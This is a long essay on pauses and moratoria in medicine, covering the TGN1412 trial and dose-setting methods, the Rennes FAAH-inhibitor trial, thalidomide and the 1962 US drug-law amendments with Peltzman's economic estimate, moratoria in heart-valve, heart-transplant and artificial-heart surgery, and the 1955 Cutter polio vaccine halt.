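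The other method starts from the lowest dose likely to have any biological effect in people, the "minimum anticipated biological effect level" or MABEL. One way to estimate it is to work out what share of the target molecules the drug would occupy:

occupancy ≈ C / (C + K_d)

Here C is the drug's concentration in the blood, and K_d is the concentration at which the drug occupies half its targets, 1.88 nanomolar for TGN1412. The first dose given to people was 0.1 mg/kg, or 7 mg for a 70 kg man. In 2.5 litres of plasma, that gives a concentration of 18.7 nanomolar, which would have occupied 18.7 / (18.7 + 1.88), or about 91 percent, of the CD28 on the T cells in his blood.

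High occupancy at the start may be acceptable for a drug that blocks its target, but Sims suggested keeping occupancy below about 10 percent for a drug that stimulates its target. A dose of 0.001 mg/kg gives a concentration of 0.187 nanomolar and an occupancy of about 9 percent.

Sims checked this against a laboratory experiment in which TGN1412's parent mouse antibody made human T cells multiply at 0.1 micrograms per millilitre. A dose of about 0.25 mg, or roughly 0.003 mg/kg, would produce that concentration in a man's plasma. Sims chose the lower of the two results, 0.001 mg/kg, which is one-hundredth of the dose the volunteers received.

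These estimates are rough. Nobody knew how the mouse antibody's strength compared with TGN1412's. Researchers later directly measured occupancy of about 45 to 80 percent at the trial's dose, compared with the 86 to 91 percent that the government's experts had calculated (*Toward experimental assessment of receptor occupancy*). Even the lowest measured figure is several times Sims's limit. A low starting dose only postpones the risk, because researchers must eventually raise it until the drug has an effect.

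### Ten minutes between volunteers

The trial was to enrol 32 men in four groups of eight, with six in each group receiving the antibody and two a placebo. Staff began infusing the first group at 8:00, starting one man every ten minutes until 9:10. The six who received TGN1412 started at 8:00, 8:20, 8:30, 8:40, 8:50 and 9:00.

*Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody TGN1412* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006), written by the doctors who treated the men, records the earliest symptom as a headache 50 minutes after an infusion. The first man therefore probably had no symptoms before about 8:50, when the fifth was already receiving the drug. Blood tests could not have warned the staff either, because an outside laboratory analysed samples taken eight hours after the infusions.

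A gap of two hours would probably have limited the injuries to one man. The lower starting dose might have spared him too.

### The reaction and the six outcomes

The men developed severe headaches, back pain, nausea and fever, and their blood pressure fell. Tumour necrosis factor, a main inflammatory signal, rose from about 3 to about 4,700 picograms per millilitre in four hours. Within eight hours their lymphocytes, the white blood cells that include T cells, had fallen to about 3 percent of the starting level. Fluid and inflammation then spread through their lungs, their kidneys began to fail, and their blood stopped clotting normally.

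Patient 6 went onto a ventilator 12 hours after his infusion. Doctors feared that the others would deteriorate too and moved them all to intensive care about four hours later. All six men needed machines to filter their blood, and received high-dose steroids and a second antibody to suppress their T cells.

| Patient | Age | Days in intensive care | Help with breathing | Problems recorded in the first 30 days |
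|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 4 | Pressurised mask | Headaches, heightened pain |
| 2 | 34 | 7 | Pressurised mask | Heightened pain |
| 3 | 31 | 7 | Pressurised mask | Heightened pain, numbness |
| 4 | 19 | 5 | Pressurised mask | Headaches |
| 5 | 28 | 11 | Ventilator | Headaches, numbness |
| 6 | 20 | 21 | Ventilator | Dead tissue on fingers and toes |

All six also had peeling skin and muscle weakness, and five had trouble concentrating and finding words. One man lost toes and fingers, according to NIBSC, the British laboratory that tested the drug, so Tyrsin and colleagues are too generous when they write that all the men eventually recovered. Doctors also warned all six that they might have health problems in the future.

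### What the regulator and the expert group found

Britain's drug regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), suspended the trial on 14 March. NIBSC's tests showed that the product was identical to the material used in the animal studies and that nobody had tampered with it. In April the agency concluded that staff had followed the protocol and that the most likely cause of the injuries was an unpredicted biological action of the drug in humans.

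The regulator's inspectors found faults at Parexel, the contract research company that ran the trial. According to The Independent's *Watchdog condemns drug trial firm*, Parexel had no formal system for 24-hour medical cover and no contract with TeGenero, and the inspectors doubted the training of the doctor who screened volunteers. Weak medical cover can make an emergency worse, but none of these faults could have caused the reaction.

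The MHRA had itself approved the protocol that Parexel followed. According to the Royal Statistical Society's account, the agency's medical assessor questioned neither the use of healthy volunteers nor the time between infusions, and called the balance of benefit and risk "favourable". The ethics committee asked about payment and the wording of the information sheet, but not about dosing eight people within two hours. A standard textbook had already recommended longer intervals in 2005.

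An expert group appointed by the health secretary and led by Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine, made 22 recommendations in December 2006. By then investigators had reproduced the reaction in the laboratory, according to Science|Business' *Action needed from industry in wake of disastrous drug trial*. Fixing the antibody to a plastic surface made human blood cells respond strongly. Chemistry World's *Experts release interim report on UK clinical trials* quoted a critic, Glover, who complained that the group had studied the science rather than the trial itself, which still needed urgent investigation. The complaint was fair with regard to the approval, because the agency that had approved the trial also carried out the only official review of its conduct.

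### Sentinel dosing and the new guidance

CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reported that Duff's group recommended giving the first dose of a high-risk drug to only one person, then waiting long enough for any reaction to develop. This approach, called sentinel dosing, could also serve as a model for releasing medical AI. The group thought patients might sometimes be more suitable than healthy volunteers for the first tests of drugs that act on the immune system. It also wanted regulators to seek independent expert advice before approving high-risk trials, and companies to share safety results from unpublished ones.

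The Royal Statistical Society went further on some points. It wanted sponsors to explain in the protocol why they had chosen the interval between dosing volunteers, and to state how long safety-related laboratory results would take. If researchers foresaw even a remote chance of a cytokine storm, it wanted the trial to take place in a hospital with full specialist care.

In 2007 the European Medicines Agency drafted a guideline for first-in-human trials of high-risk products. It covered how to calculate the first dose, how to increase later doses, and how long to wait between volunteers. One method it included for setting the first dose was the minimal anticipated biological effect level (MABEL). FDA slides on the draft list three reasons for treating a product as high-risk, all of which would have applied to TGN1412: how it acts, the nature of its target, and doubts about whether animals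 are a good model.

### What stopped and what continued

The trial ended after its first group, and development of the antibody stopped. TeGenero filed for insolvency in July 2006, saying that the trial had made it impossible to attract further investment (Outsourcing-Pharma's *Northwick trial tragedy* (2007)). The company was far more vulnerable than the University of Pennsylvania or Sarepta because it was small and TGN1412 was its main project.

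Some commentators called for a moratorium on first-in-human trials of all monoclonal antibodies, but the MHRA chose a narrower restriction. From 1 May 2006 it would not authorise a first-in-human trial of an antibody, or of another molecule that acted on the immune system in a new way, without additional expert advice on whether the same reaction might occur. It identified six such studies that were approved or awaiting approval but had not started, and their sponsors all agreed to wait for the advice.

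The restriction was well matched to the risk. TGN1412's mechanism was unusual even among antibodies, and most antibody trials did not carry the same danger. Seven years after the trial, BBC News' *Northwick Park drug trial disaster* reported that applications for clinical trials in Britain had stayed at 900 to 1,000 a year since 2004. That total includes every kind of drug, so antibody trials could have fallen while it held steady, and it doesn't measure changes in investment or press sentiment.

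### The antibody's return

TheraMAB, a Russian company, acquired TGN1412 and renamed it TAB08. Its researchers used a new test in which they grew blood cells close together for two days to restore the missing background signal. Regulatory T cells responded to much lower doses than the cells that caused the cytokine storm did, so a safe and useful dose seemed possible.

A new trial in healthy men, which BioCentury's *TGN1412* (2015) dates to 2013, started at 0.1 micrograms per kilogram, one-thousandth of the London dose, and gradually increased to 7 micrograms per kilogram. The researchers found no release of the inflammatory signals. At the highest doses, every volunteer's blood briefly contained interleukin-10, a sign that regulatory T cells were active. Sims's suggested starting dose, 1 microgram per kilogram, is well within this range, so it probably would not have harmed the Northwick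 Park volunteers.

TheraMAB then treated 18 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Most improved, with brief fevers as the main side effect, but the trial had no comparison group. A larger controlled trial followed. Patsnap's *Theralizumab*, a commercial database entry under the drug's generic name, listed development as discontinued at phase 2 in November 2025, without giving a reason. The 2006 disaster delayed the antibody by about seven years, but development may have ended for reasons unrelated to safety.

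### Rennes, 2016

In January 2016, a first-in-human trial in Rennes, France, caused injuries that sentinel dosing on the first day would not have prevented. The drug, BIA 10-2474, blocked FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down one of the body's own cannabis-like substances. Its developer, the Portuguese company Bial, hoped to use it against pain and anxiety. Mallet, Dubray and Dualé (2016), in *FAAH inhibitors in the limelight, but regrettably*, report that volunteers had taken single doses of up to 100 mg without serious harm. After five or six daily doses, six people in the group taking the highest repeated dose had serious reactions, and one of them died of a bleed in the brain.

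Animal tests had produced possible warnings. *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition*, a 2026 review, notes that some animals died during tests to find the maximum tolerated dose, and that others showed weakness and poor coordination at doses below the toxic level.

This time, trials of other companies' drugs stopped too. FDA placed a clinical hold on all trials of FAAH inhibitors, although the death had occurred in France. *A Personal Retrospective* recounts that Johnson & Johnson suspended its trial for anxiety and depression, and Pfizer suspended trials for Tourette syndrome and cannabis dependence. *The effects of inhibition of fatty acid amide hydrolase (FAAH) by JNJ-42165279* reports that a Johnson & Johnson trial in social anxiety disorder was on hold from January to December 2016.

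The halt was broader than the one in 2006 because the drugs shared a mechanism. If blocking FAAH had caused the brain injuries, every drug in the class would have been dangerous. The FDA and the European Medicines Agency eventually concluded that BIA 10-2474 caused the injuries by acting on something other than FAAH. *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* adds that hundreds of people had taken other FAAH inhibitors without similar harm.

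Trials resumed slowly, and many of those paused in 2016 were never finished, according to *What we have learned about the endocannabinoid system in developmental psychopathology*. The accident only partly explains the drugs' poor record since, because later trials in depression and post-traumatic stress disorder failed to show a benefit.

The 2007 guidance focused on a drug's first use in people, but the Rennes volunteers were harmed in a later part of an early-phase trial. In 2017 the European Medicines Agency revised the guideline to cover repeated doses and trials that combine several parts under one protocol.

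## Thalidomide: thousands of injured children and a new drug law

Thalidomide injured children before they were born, and doctors took about five years to identify the cause. By then it had affected more than 10,000 children in dozens of countries. In London and Rennes, by contrast, the volunteers fell ill within hours or days, under observation by doctors who knew what they had taken.

### From launch to withdrawal

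Chemie Grünenthal, a family-run West German company that made penicillin, developed thalidomide as a safer alternative to barbiturate sedatives. It launched the drug in 1957 as Contergan, which people could buy without a prescription, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*.

The claim that thalidomide was safe rested largely on animal tests, in which even very high doses killed few animals. *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil* describes how the company applied these results to people in 1956. The company printed leaflets recommending the drug for complaints including poor concentration, premenstrual syndrome and tuberculosis. The leaflets also recommended it for pregnant women, although nobody had tested it on them.

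Thalidomide also relieved nausea, so doctors gave it to women with morning sickness. Companies sold it under various names in 46 countries (Vargesson, 2015, *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*) and gave doctors free samples to hand out. In Britain, a drinks company called Distillers distributed it. *The health and quality of life of Thalidomide survivors as they age* notes that the drug was marketed there as an entirely safe treatment for the discomforts of pregnancy.

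The first published warning came in December 1960, when Leslie Florence, a Scottish family doctor, wrote to the British Medical Journal about patients who had developed their own symptoms after taking thalidomide for between eight months and two years. They had tingling in their feet and then their hands, cold fingers and toes, cramps and sometimes poor coordination. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* reports that these symptoms subsided when the patients stopped taking the drug.

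Meanwhile, doctors were seeing more babies with phocomelia, a rare condition in which the long bones of a limb are short or missing, so that a hand may grow almost directly from the shoulder. They considered inherited disease, pollution and radiation from nuclear tests as possible causes, according to *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)*, a profile of the American doctor who later investigated the outbreak. In November 1961, the German physician Widukind Lenz linked the condition to thalidomide. William McBride, an Australian obstetrician, independently reached the same conclusion and published it in The Lancet in December.

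Vargesson writes that early reports of birth defects met with denials that thalidomide was responsible, and that advertisements called the drug completely safe until its withdrawal. Sales ended in West Germany and Britain in November 1961. Most other countries had withdrawn the drug by 1962, some of them months after Lenz's warning. The wave of birth defects then ended, which was strong evidence that thalidomide had caused it.

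Grünenthal maintains that it tested thalidomide by the standards of the time. People still dispute which tests it carried out and when it learned of the danger. Prosecutors never won a conviction against the company or any individual. Grünenthal apologised in 2012 without admitting liability.

### Why doctors took so long to see the harm

Thalidomide damages an embryo only if the mother takes it between about 20 and 36 days after fertilisation. A woman with a regular four-week cycle is less than a week late at the start of that window, so she could take a tablet to help her sleep before she knew she was pregnant. The injury became visible at birth, about eight months later, in the child rather than in the patient who had taken the drug. Most people who took thalidomide were not in early pregnancy and had good results, which reassured their doctors.

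No one routinely collected reports of side effects. *The Duogynon controversy* explains that West Germany had no effective drug law or oversight at the time, and that scientists and clinicians communicated poorly. People could buy the drug without a prescription or get it as a free sample, so there was often no record that a mother had taken it. Discovering the harm therefore depended on what *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil* calls "alert practitioners". Phocomelia was easier for them to notice because it was rare and conspicuous. If thalidomide had only made heart defects more frequent, doctors might have taken much longer to notice, because heart defects are common.

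More animal tests might not have exposed the danger, because mice, the usual test animals, are less sensitive to thalidomide than rabbits and monkeys. According to Vargesson, the disaster was the first to show that species can react differently to a drug. The makers of TGN1412 later had the same problem with macaques.

The same gaps in the records make the number of victims uncertain. The usual estimate is about 5,000 children in West Germany and at least 10,000 worldwide. *Socio-historical analysis* gives 3,000, but counts only reported limb malformations in the five years after the first known case in 1956. Up to 40 percent of severely affected babies died in infancy. Thalidomide also caused an unknown number of miscarriages and stillbirths, and nobody knows how many women took it.

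### The near miss in the United States

An American company applied to FDA to sell thalidomide as Kevadon, and the application was one of the first assignments of a new medical officer, Frances Kelsey. Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved the drug, according to Clarke's FDA article *50 Years Ago*. Reports of nerve damage and the possible effects in pregnancy worried Kelsey. FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* recounts that the company kept sending material and she kept asking for reliable evidence, until the news arrived from Germany and Australia about a year later.

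The Cato Institute (2024), which generally favours less regulation, points out that FDA was still reviewing thalidomide and might well have approved it eventually. Popular accounts often say, incorrectly, that the agency had rejected it. Kelsey's delay protected Americans because it gave the harm time to appear elsewhere.

Some Americans were still exposed to thalidomide, because the law let companies distribute unapproved drugs to doctors for "investigational" use with almost no supervision. Seidman reports in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that 1,200 American doctors received more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets and gave them to about 20,000 patients, of whom 624 were reported to be pregnant. Ten women who took these tablets in early pregnancy had babies with deformities. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* puts the American total at 17, including women who had obtained the drug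 abroad. Both counts may be too low, because doctors did not have to tell patients that the drug was experimental, and some mothers may never have known what they had taken.

### The 1962 amendments

Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly about high prices and exaggerated advertising. His bill was before Congress when the American thalidomide story broke in the summer of 1962, and the publicity helped it pass that year as the Kefauver-Harris Amendments.

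| | Under the 1938 law | After the 1962 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed for approval | Safety | Safety, and effectiveness shown in well-controlled studies |
| If FDA took no action | The company could start selling after 60 days | The company had to wait for approval |
| Tests on people | Almost no supervision | The company filed a plan first, and FDA could stop the tests |
| Patients in tests | Doctors could keep quiet about the drug's experimental status | Patients had to consent |

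The amendments also gave FDA control over prescription drug advertising and required it to review the effectiveness of medicines approved since 1938. The agency's power to stop trials, which it used against the University of Pennsylvania's gene therapy institute in 2000, dates from this law.

The new law's best-known requirement, proof of effectiveness, had little to do with thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative. William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, two drug researchers quoted by the Cato Institute, argued that the law would not have kept thalidomide off the American market. The rules on human testing were more relevant, since loosely supervised experimental use of the drug had injured American babies.

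Other governments tightened their laws less. Britain set up a committee in 1963 to review the safety of new drugs before sale, but did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. A European directive of 1965 required companies to obtain authorisation before selling a medicine.

Applications for new drugs in the United States grew much longer. Seidman cites Parke-Davis, which submitted 27 pages for a drug in 1938, 430 for one in 1958, 12,370 for a contraceptive in 1962 and about 72,000 for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968. The amendments cannot explain all of this growth, because much of it had happened by 1962, the year they passed.

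### Peltzman's estimate

Fewer new drugs reached the American market after 1962. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 "new chemical entities" (drugs made from a single chemical that nobody had sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to estimate how many new drugs there would have been without the new law.

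He assumed that companies want a certain number of drugs on the market, depending on its size, and that each year they close part of the gap between that number and what they already have:

n_t = a + b·X_{t−2} + c·P_{t−2} − k·N_{t−1}

Here n_t is the number of new drugs in year t, and N_{t−1} is the total introduced through the previous year. X and P are the logarithms of three-year averages of prescriptions sold and spending on doctors' services, respectively, with a two-year delay for development. Peltzman estimated a, b, c and k from data for 1948 to 1962. His estimate of k was 0.67, so companies closed about two-thirds of the gap each year.

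The model reproduced earlier swings well, including a fall from 63 new drugs in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Given figures for the years after 1962, it predicted an average of 41 new drugs a year. Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall from that prediction, about 25 drugs a year, to the amendments.

Fewer new drugs would be no loss if the missing ones were useless, but Peltzman concluded that the law had prevented little waste. He reasoned that doctors would have tried useless drugs and then abandoned them, yet the drugs introduced from 1960 to 1962 had the same average market share, 8.3 percent, after one year and after four.

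Peltzman estimated the benefits lost through missing drugs at $300 million to $400 million a year, and the cost of weaker price competition at about $50 million. After subtracting the savings on ineffective drugs, he compared the net loss to a 5 to 10 percent tax on Americans' prescription drug spending. He warned against taking the figures too literally. They also left out any benefit from preventing another thalidomide, which he considered separately.

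### The objections

The main weakness is the assumption that the law caused the fall that the model cannot explain. Anything else that changed around 1962 could have produced the same shortfall. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, listed several possibilities. Chemists might have used up the easier discoveries of the 1950s, or better science might have made safety tests more expensive. Thalidomide might also have frightened doctors and companies directly. The economist Stanley Lebergott had argued that this fear would have reduced the number of new drugs even if the FDA had done nothing.

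To separate these causes, Grabowski and his colleagues compared the United States with Britain, where companies faced similar scientific problems. Thalidomide had injured far more children in Britain, but the law there changed much less in the 1960s. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. The researchers estimated that the American rules had raised the cost of each new drug by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, which accounted for a little over a third of the total increase.

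This supports Peltzman's view that the law reduced innovation, but not his claim that it explained the whole decline. It also gives some evidence on whether the disaster itself discouraged innovation. British productivity fell steadily, by about 15 percent a year, without a clear break when the thalidomide news came out. This evidence is thin, because the British figures start only in 1960 and the estimated sudden drop of about 30 percent in 1963 was too imprecise to distinguish from no drop.

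FDA officials raised a different objection at Senate hearings in 1973. They said the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years, so the country had lost only minor ones. Peltzman replied that an unpublished version of FDA's own list showed a significant decline. Senator Gaylord Nelson demanded that he name one valuable drug that Britain had and America lacked. Peltzman had mentioned two heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol, but he declined to argue about pharmacology, since his method did not depend on particular drugs. Seidman notes that doctors discovered further side effects of these drugs after Britain began using them, so the delay may also have spared some American patients.

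By 1974 the head of FDA's drug bureau had conceded that some drugs available abroad would be useful to Americans and that the legal standards inevitably caused some delay, but he still opposed repealing the amendments. Seidman thought Congress gave more weight to identifiable victims than to patients who died waiting for a drug. FDA's commissioner had complained that he could not find a single hearing about the agency's failure to approve a medicine.

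Even by the most critical estimates, the introduction of new drugs slowed but did not stop. American companies still introduced about 15 new chemical entities a year in the late 1960s, and the industry's research spending rose severalfold. Thalidomide's harm came from one compound, and withdrawing it ended the outbreak. Companies had many other medicines to sell and could pay for the extra tests, whereas a single failed trial left TeGenero with almost nothing.

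### The drug's return

In 1965 the physician Jacob Sheskin reported that thalidomide was effective against erythema nodosum leprosum, a painful inflammatory complication of leprosy. In the 1970s an FDA lawyer told Seidman that thalidomide would be on the market if it cured leukaemia. Doctors now also use it for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. A risk that was unacceptable for a sleeping pill could be worth taking for a serious illness, as long as pregnant women did not take the drug.

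Doctors and pharmacists therefore supply thalidomide under special controls, such as the System for Thalidomide Education and Prescribing Safety (S.T.E.P.S.), which monitors patients to make sure they are not pregnant during treatment. Vargesson describes such schemes as successful. They aim to prevent exposure during pregnancy, when the drug does its worst damage, so patients who cannot become pregnant can benefit from it.

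The controls work only if the tablets stay with the patient. In Brazil, where leprosy is still common, some patients have shared their thalidomide with people who did not know the danger. Children there have again been born with the same injuries, and Brazilian researchers now monitor birth defects for further cases.

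## Pauses in heart surgery and vaccination

The FDA can stop a drug trial, but no agency licenses operations, so when a new kind of surgery goes badly, the surgeons, their hospitals and referring doctors must decide whether to continue. The historian Judith Swazey and the sociologist Renée Fox studied these decisions. In their 1970 essay on heart valve surgery, they described a clinical moratorium as a suspension, lasting weeks or years, of the use of a still-experimental treatment on patients.

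In Swazey and Fox's account, a moratorium usually comes early, when most patients die and nobody can say whether the idea, the technique or the choice of patients is at fault. Surgeons have reasons to continue because the patients would probably die without surgery and they learn something from each operation. Pressure to stop comes from the surgeons' own doubts, from colleagues and hospitals, and sometimes from the public. The pause ends when new knowledge, often from the laboratory, improves the patients' chances. Swazey and Fox therefore saw a moratorium as a normal stage in developing a treatment.

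Other pauses have no such end in view. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for the US bioethics commission that considered human cloning, distinguishes a true moratorium from "a ban I don't want to call a ban". A moratorium can also turn into a ban by neglect. US rules required an Ethics Advisory Board to review research on in vitro fertilisation before it could receive federal money, but the board closed in 1980. With no one left to approve the research, federal funding stayed blocked while private clinics carried on. In 1988 a congressional agency observed that the government had lost its most direct way of influencing the field.

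### Mitral valve surgery, 1923 to 1948

Rheumatic fever can scar the heart's mitral valve until its two leaflets fuse and blood can hardly pass. In May 1923 the Boston surgeon Elliott Cutler pushed a knife through the wall of a 12-year-old girl's beating heart and cut the valve without being able to see it. She died of pneumonia four and a half years later, according to Bortolotti, Vendramin and colleagues (2023), in *Closed Mitral Valvotomy*.

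Cutler then built a device that relieved the narrowing by making the valve leak in a controlled way. Brigham Health, the successor of his hospital, recounts that all seven patients on whom he used it died and that he stopped in 1929. That year he and his colleague Claude Beck published their results under the subtitle "Final Report of All Surgical Cases", which the Wood Library-Museum's *The History of Anesthesiology* reprints.

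*Minimally Invasive Mitral Valve Surgery* dates a moratorium on these operations to 1929 but does not name anyone who called it. Cutler's own decision partly explains the halt, and so does the attitude of cardiologists. In 1925 the British surgeon Henry Souttar had opened a patient's valve with his finger, without cutting it. Sellors wrote in *Surgical Aspects of Rheumatic Heart Disease* (1969) that no one ever offered Souttar another patient. Medical students were taught that the disease lay mainly in the heart muscle, so repairing the valve seemed pointless. Surgeons complained of the "dead hand of medical cardiology", though Sellors admitted that this was not quite fair, because surgery was not ready either.

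Operations resumed in 1948. After some failures, Charles Bailey separated the valve leaflets along the lines where they had fused, which widened the opening without causing a leak. Dwight Harken performed a similar operation six days later. In the first 200 operations done through the right side of the chest, 8 percent of patients died in hospital. In a later series of 3,724 patients, fewer than 4 percent died.

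This history fits Swazey and Fox's theory in most respects. The surgeon's own results and his colleagues' reluctance caused the pause, and a better technique ended it. But the pause also stopped Souttar's gentler method, which had not failed. One patient was not enough to prove that it worked, and without referrals he could not test it further. *History of Surgery for Mitral Stenosis* (2022) partly blames the surgeons for failing to spread their ideas to a sceptical profession.

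### Heart transplantation

Christiaan Barnard performed the first heart transplant in December 1967. At a meeting of the American College of Cardiology in early 1968, three eminent cardiologists, including the college's new president, called for a moratorium of at least three months. Time magazine asked Barnard whether he would comply, and he answered, "No, I would not." The National Academy of Sciences' medical board considered experimental transplants appropriate, but only for teams with enough experience and proper facilities.

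Senator Walter Mondale proposed a presidential commission to study medical research. Barnard told a Senate subcommittee that a commission controlling American doctors would put them so far behind him within a few years that they would never catch up. C. Walton Lillehei, one of Barnard's former teachers, thought surgeons should make the decisions and dismissed the critics as people frustrated by their own inability to create.

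The call for a pause failed. In *History of Heart Transplantation*, Stolf (2017) counts 102 transplants by the end of 1968, in 52 centres across 17 countries. In *Heart Transplant Moratorium*, Fox and Swazey give 105 for that year. By either count, the average centre had performed about two, so most teams had little chance to learn from their own mistakes.

The patients' main problem was rejection, in which the immune system attacks the new heart. The available drugs controlled it poorly and left patients open to infection. In São Paulo, the first recipient died of rejection on the 28th day, the second lived for just over a year, and the third died of infection on the 60th day. The best-known survivor was Philip Blaiberg, Barnard's second patient, who left hospital and lived for 19 months. *The first human heart transplant and further advances in cardiac transplantation* credits him, perhaps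 more than any other single factor, with sustaining some optimism.

Surgeons began to stop transplanting hearts when they saw their own results. The Montreal Heart Institute suspended its programme in January 1969. Denton Cooley's group in Houston, one of the busiest in the world, declared a moratorium after finding that its patients did not survive long. Cooley recalled in *Transplant innovation and ethical challenges* that the group's longest survivor lived for two years. Worldwide, surgeons performed 50 heart transplants in 1969, fewer than 20 in 1970 and 10 in 1971.

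In a panel discussion published with Cooley's article, the cardiologist James Young recalled that Life magazine had listed all 102 transplants done by 1970, with perhaps two or three of the patients still alive (*Transplant innovation and ethical challenges*). That total is often cited in connection with this pause, but Stolf's yearly figures add up to between 150 and 175 by the end of 1970, so it probably covers only the first year or so. Young's impression that very few patients survived is consistent with the other accounts.

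Fox and Swazey found that people involved kept asking whether a moratorium had already happened. Nobody declared one for the whole field. Montreal's suspension applied only to its own institution, and the wider decline came from many separate decisions. In 1970 several surgeons publicly predicted a revival in the fourth year, but there were only ten operations in the fourth year.

Cooley remembered Stanford as the only group that continued heart transplants. Stolf names Stanford, Cape Town, Paris, and Richmond, Virginia, where the surgeon was Richard Lower, formerly of the Stanford group. Stolf's list is more specific and probably right. At least two of the four groups had unusually long laboratory experience. Lower and Norman Shumway had published results from dog transplants at Stanford in 1960, and by 1965 their group had kept a dog alive for 250 days with drugs.

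Stanford's transplant patients gave its doctors a reason to find a better way to detect rejection, which they had identified mainly from changes in the heart's electrical signal. In the early 1970s Philip Caves developed a way there to take tiny samples of heart muscle with an instrument passed through a vein, so doctors could see rejection directly and adjust the drugs. Doctors also began using rabbit antibodies against T cells, which improved survival, according to *Heart Transplant Rejection*.

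The decisive drug was cyclosporine, which suppresses T cells more selectively than earlier drugs. Surgeons began using it in kidney transplants in 1978, and Stanford gave it to heart patients in 1980. The number of heart transplant centres and operations then rose quickly. About 40 years after the first heart transplant, Cooley put one-year survival in the United States at around 90 percent.

Heart surgeons would probably have adopted cyclosporine even if every programme had closed, because it had already worked in kidney transplants. But they would have had less experience in selecting patients and detecting rejection, and heart transplantation might have revived more slowly. Because the moratorium was voluntary, the groups best prepared to continue could do so. A compulsory pause in 1968 might have spared dozens of patients an operation that shortened their lives, but it would also have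 stopped Stanford's programme unless it had exempted experienced teams, as the National Academy proposed.

### The artificial heart

Cooley implanted the first artificial heart in a human in April 1969, to keep a patient alive until a donor heart arrived. The patient lived for 64 hours on the device and died 32 hours after the transplant. Time's *Transplants* predicted that the furore would make surgeons extremely hesitant to repeat the operation. Cooley also performed the next implant listed in the Institute of Medicine's *A Chronology of the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute Artificial Heart Program*, in 1981.

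In 1982 William DeVries implanted the Jarvik-7, which an external air pump drove through hoses, into Barney Clark, a retired dentist, as a permanent replacement. Clark suffered seizures, a broken valve and periods of confusion, and died after 112 days without leaving hospital. Fox and Swazey documented irregularities in how the University of Utah's ethics board had approved the experiment and called the case "fundamentally unethical". Much of the public saw Clark as a hero, according to the History News Network's *Hero or Victim?*

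Four more patients received the Jarvik-7 as a permanent heart. Jarvik reports in *Robert Jarvik, MD on the Jarvik-7* that one bled to death within about a week, two lived for 10 and 14 months, and William Schroeder lived for 620 days with serious complications. The controversy that puzzled Swazey and colleagues in 1986 had by then included 20 years of special federal studies, reports and hearings. The government had paid for artificial heart research since 1964, and one possible explanation for the controversy is that this gave Congress an interest in the results that it did not have in the first transplants.

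The harm was also easy to attribute to the device. The Los Angeles Times' *Infections Limit Use of Jarvik Heart, Study Finds* reported that by 1988 researchers had concluded that infections from the Jarvik-7 were unavoidable, and doctors wanted a 30-day limit on its use. DeVries was still looking for his fifth patient.

That May the federal heart institute announced that it would stop funding four contracts, together worth more than $22 million, to develop a fully implantable heart. Its director cited the complications, as well as a shortage of money and progress in pumps that assist the patient's own heart instead of replacing it. Senators Orrin Hatch and Edward Kennedy led the push to reverse the decision, and the contracts resumed. According to the Institute of Medicine's *History and Methods of This Evaluation*, the funding was then secure until 1993. Political support can therefore end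 a halt before the technical problem behind it is solved.

Meanwhile, surgeons had found a use for the Jarvik-7 in which its faults mattered less. By April 1989 they had used it as a temporary bridge to transplant in 92 patients, of whom 63 received donor hearts and 35 survived. According to the National Academies, the FDA withdrew permission for US trials of the device in 1990 because of doubts about the manufacturer's production and quality control. Under Swazey and Fox's theory, a pause should end when the treatment improves. The Jarvik-7 improved little, but surgeons narrowed its purpose from replacing a heart for life to keeping a patient alive for weeks.

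### The Cutter polio vaccine, 1955

Unlike these operations, vaccines are given to millions of mostly healthy people, and governments rather than doctors usually decide to pause them.

On 12 April 1955 researchers announced that Jonas Salk's polio vaccine was safe and effective. The US government licensed it the same day, and several companies began shipping it immediately. The vaccine contained poliovirus that manufacturers had killed with formaldehyde. At Cutter Laboratories in Berkeley, California, the process left live virus in some batches, and the safety tests missed it. In 1954 Bernice Eddy, a government scientist, had seen Cutter's vaccine paralyse monkeys and warned her superiors, but they did not stop its release.

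Within two weeks doctors were reporting paralysis in vaccinated children, often starting in the injected arm. Cutter withdrew its vaccine on 27 April. Early in May the Surgeon General, Leonard Scheele, suspended all polio vaccination while inspectors examined each manufacturer, because nobody yet knew whether other factories had made the same mistake.

| | Cutter polio vaccine, 1955 | Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine, 2021 |
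|---|---|---|
| Exposed | About 120,000 doses containing live virus | About 6.8 million doses before the pause |
| Harmed | About 40,000 mild infections; 56 vaccinated children and 113 of their contacts paralysed; 10 deaths in all | 6 women with rare blood clots, 1 of whom died, when the pause began; 15 women, 3 of whom died, when it ended |
| What stopped | Cutter's vaccine for good, then all polio vaccination | One company's vaccine |
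| Length | About a week until inspectors cleared the first batches; large-scale vaccination resumed in the autumn | 10 days |
| Afterwards | Wide use of the other companies' vaccines | Little further use; the authorisation ended in 2023 |

Counts of the 1955 injuries vary. Federal epidemiologists linked 260 polio cases to Cutter's vaccine. Of these, 192 were paralytic, slightly more than the table shows.

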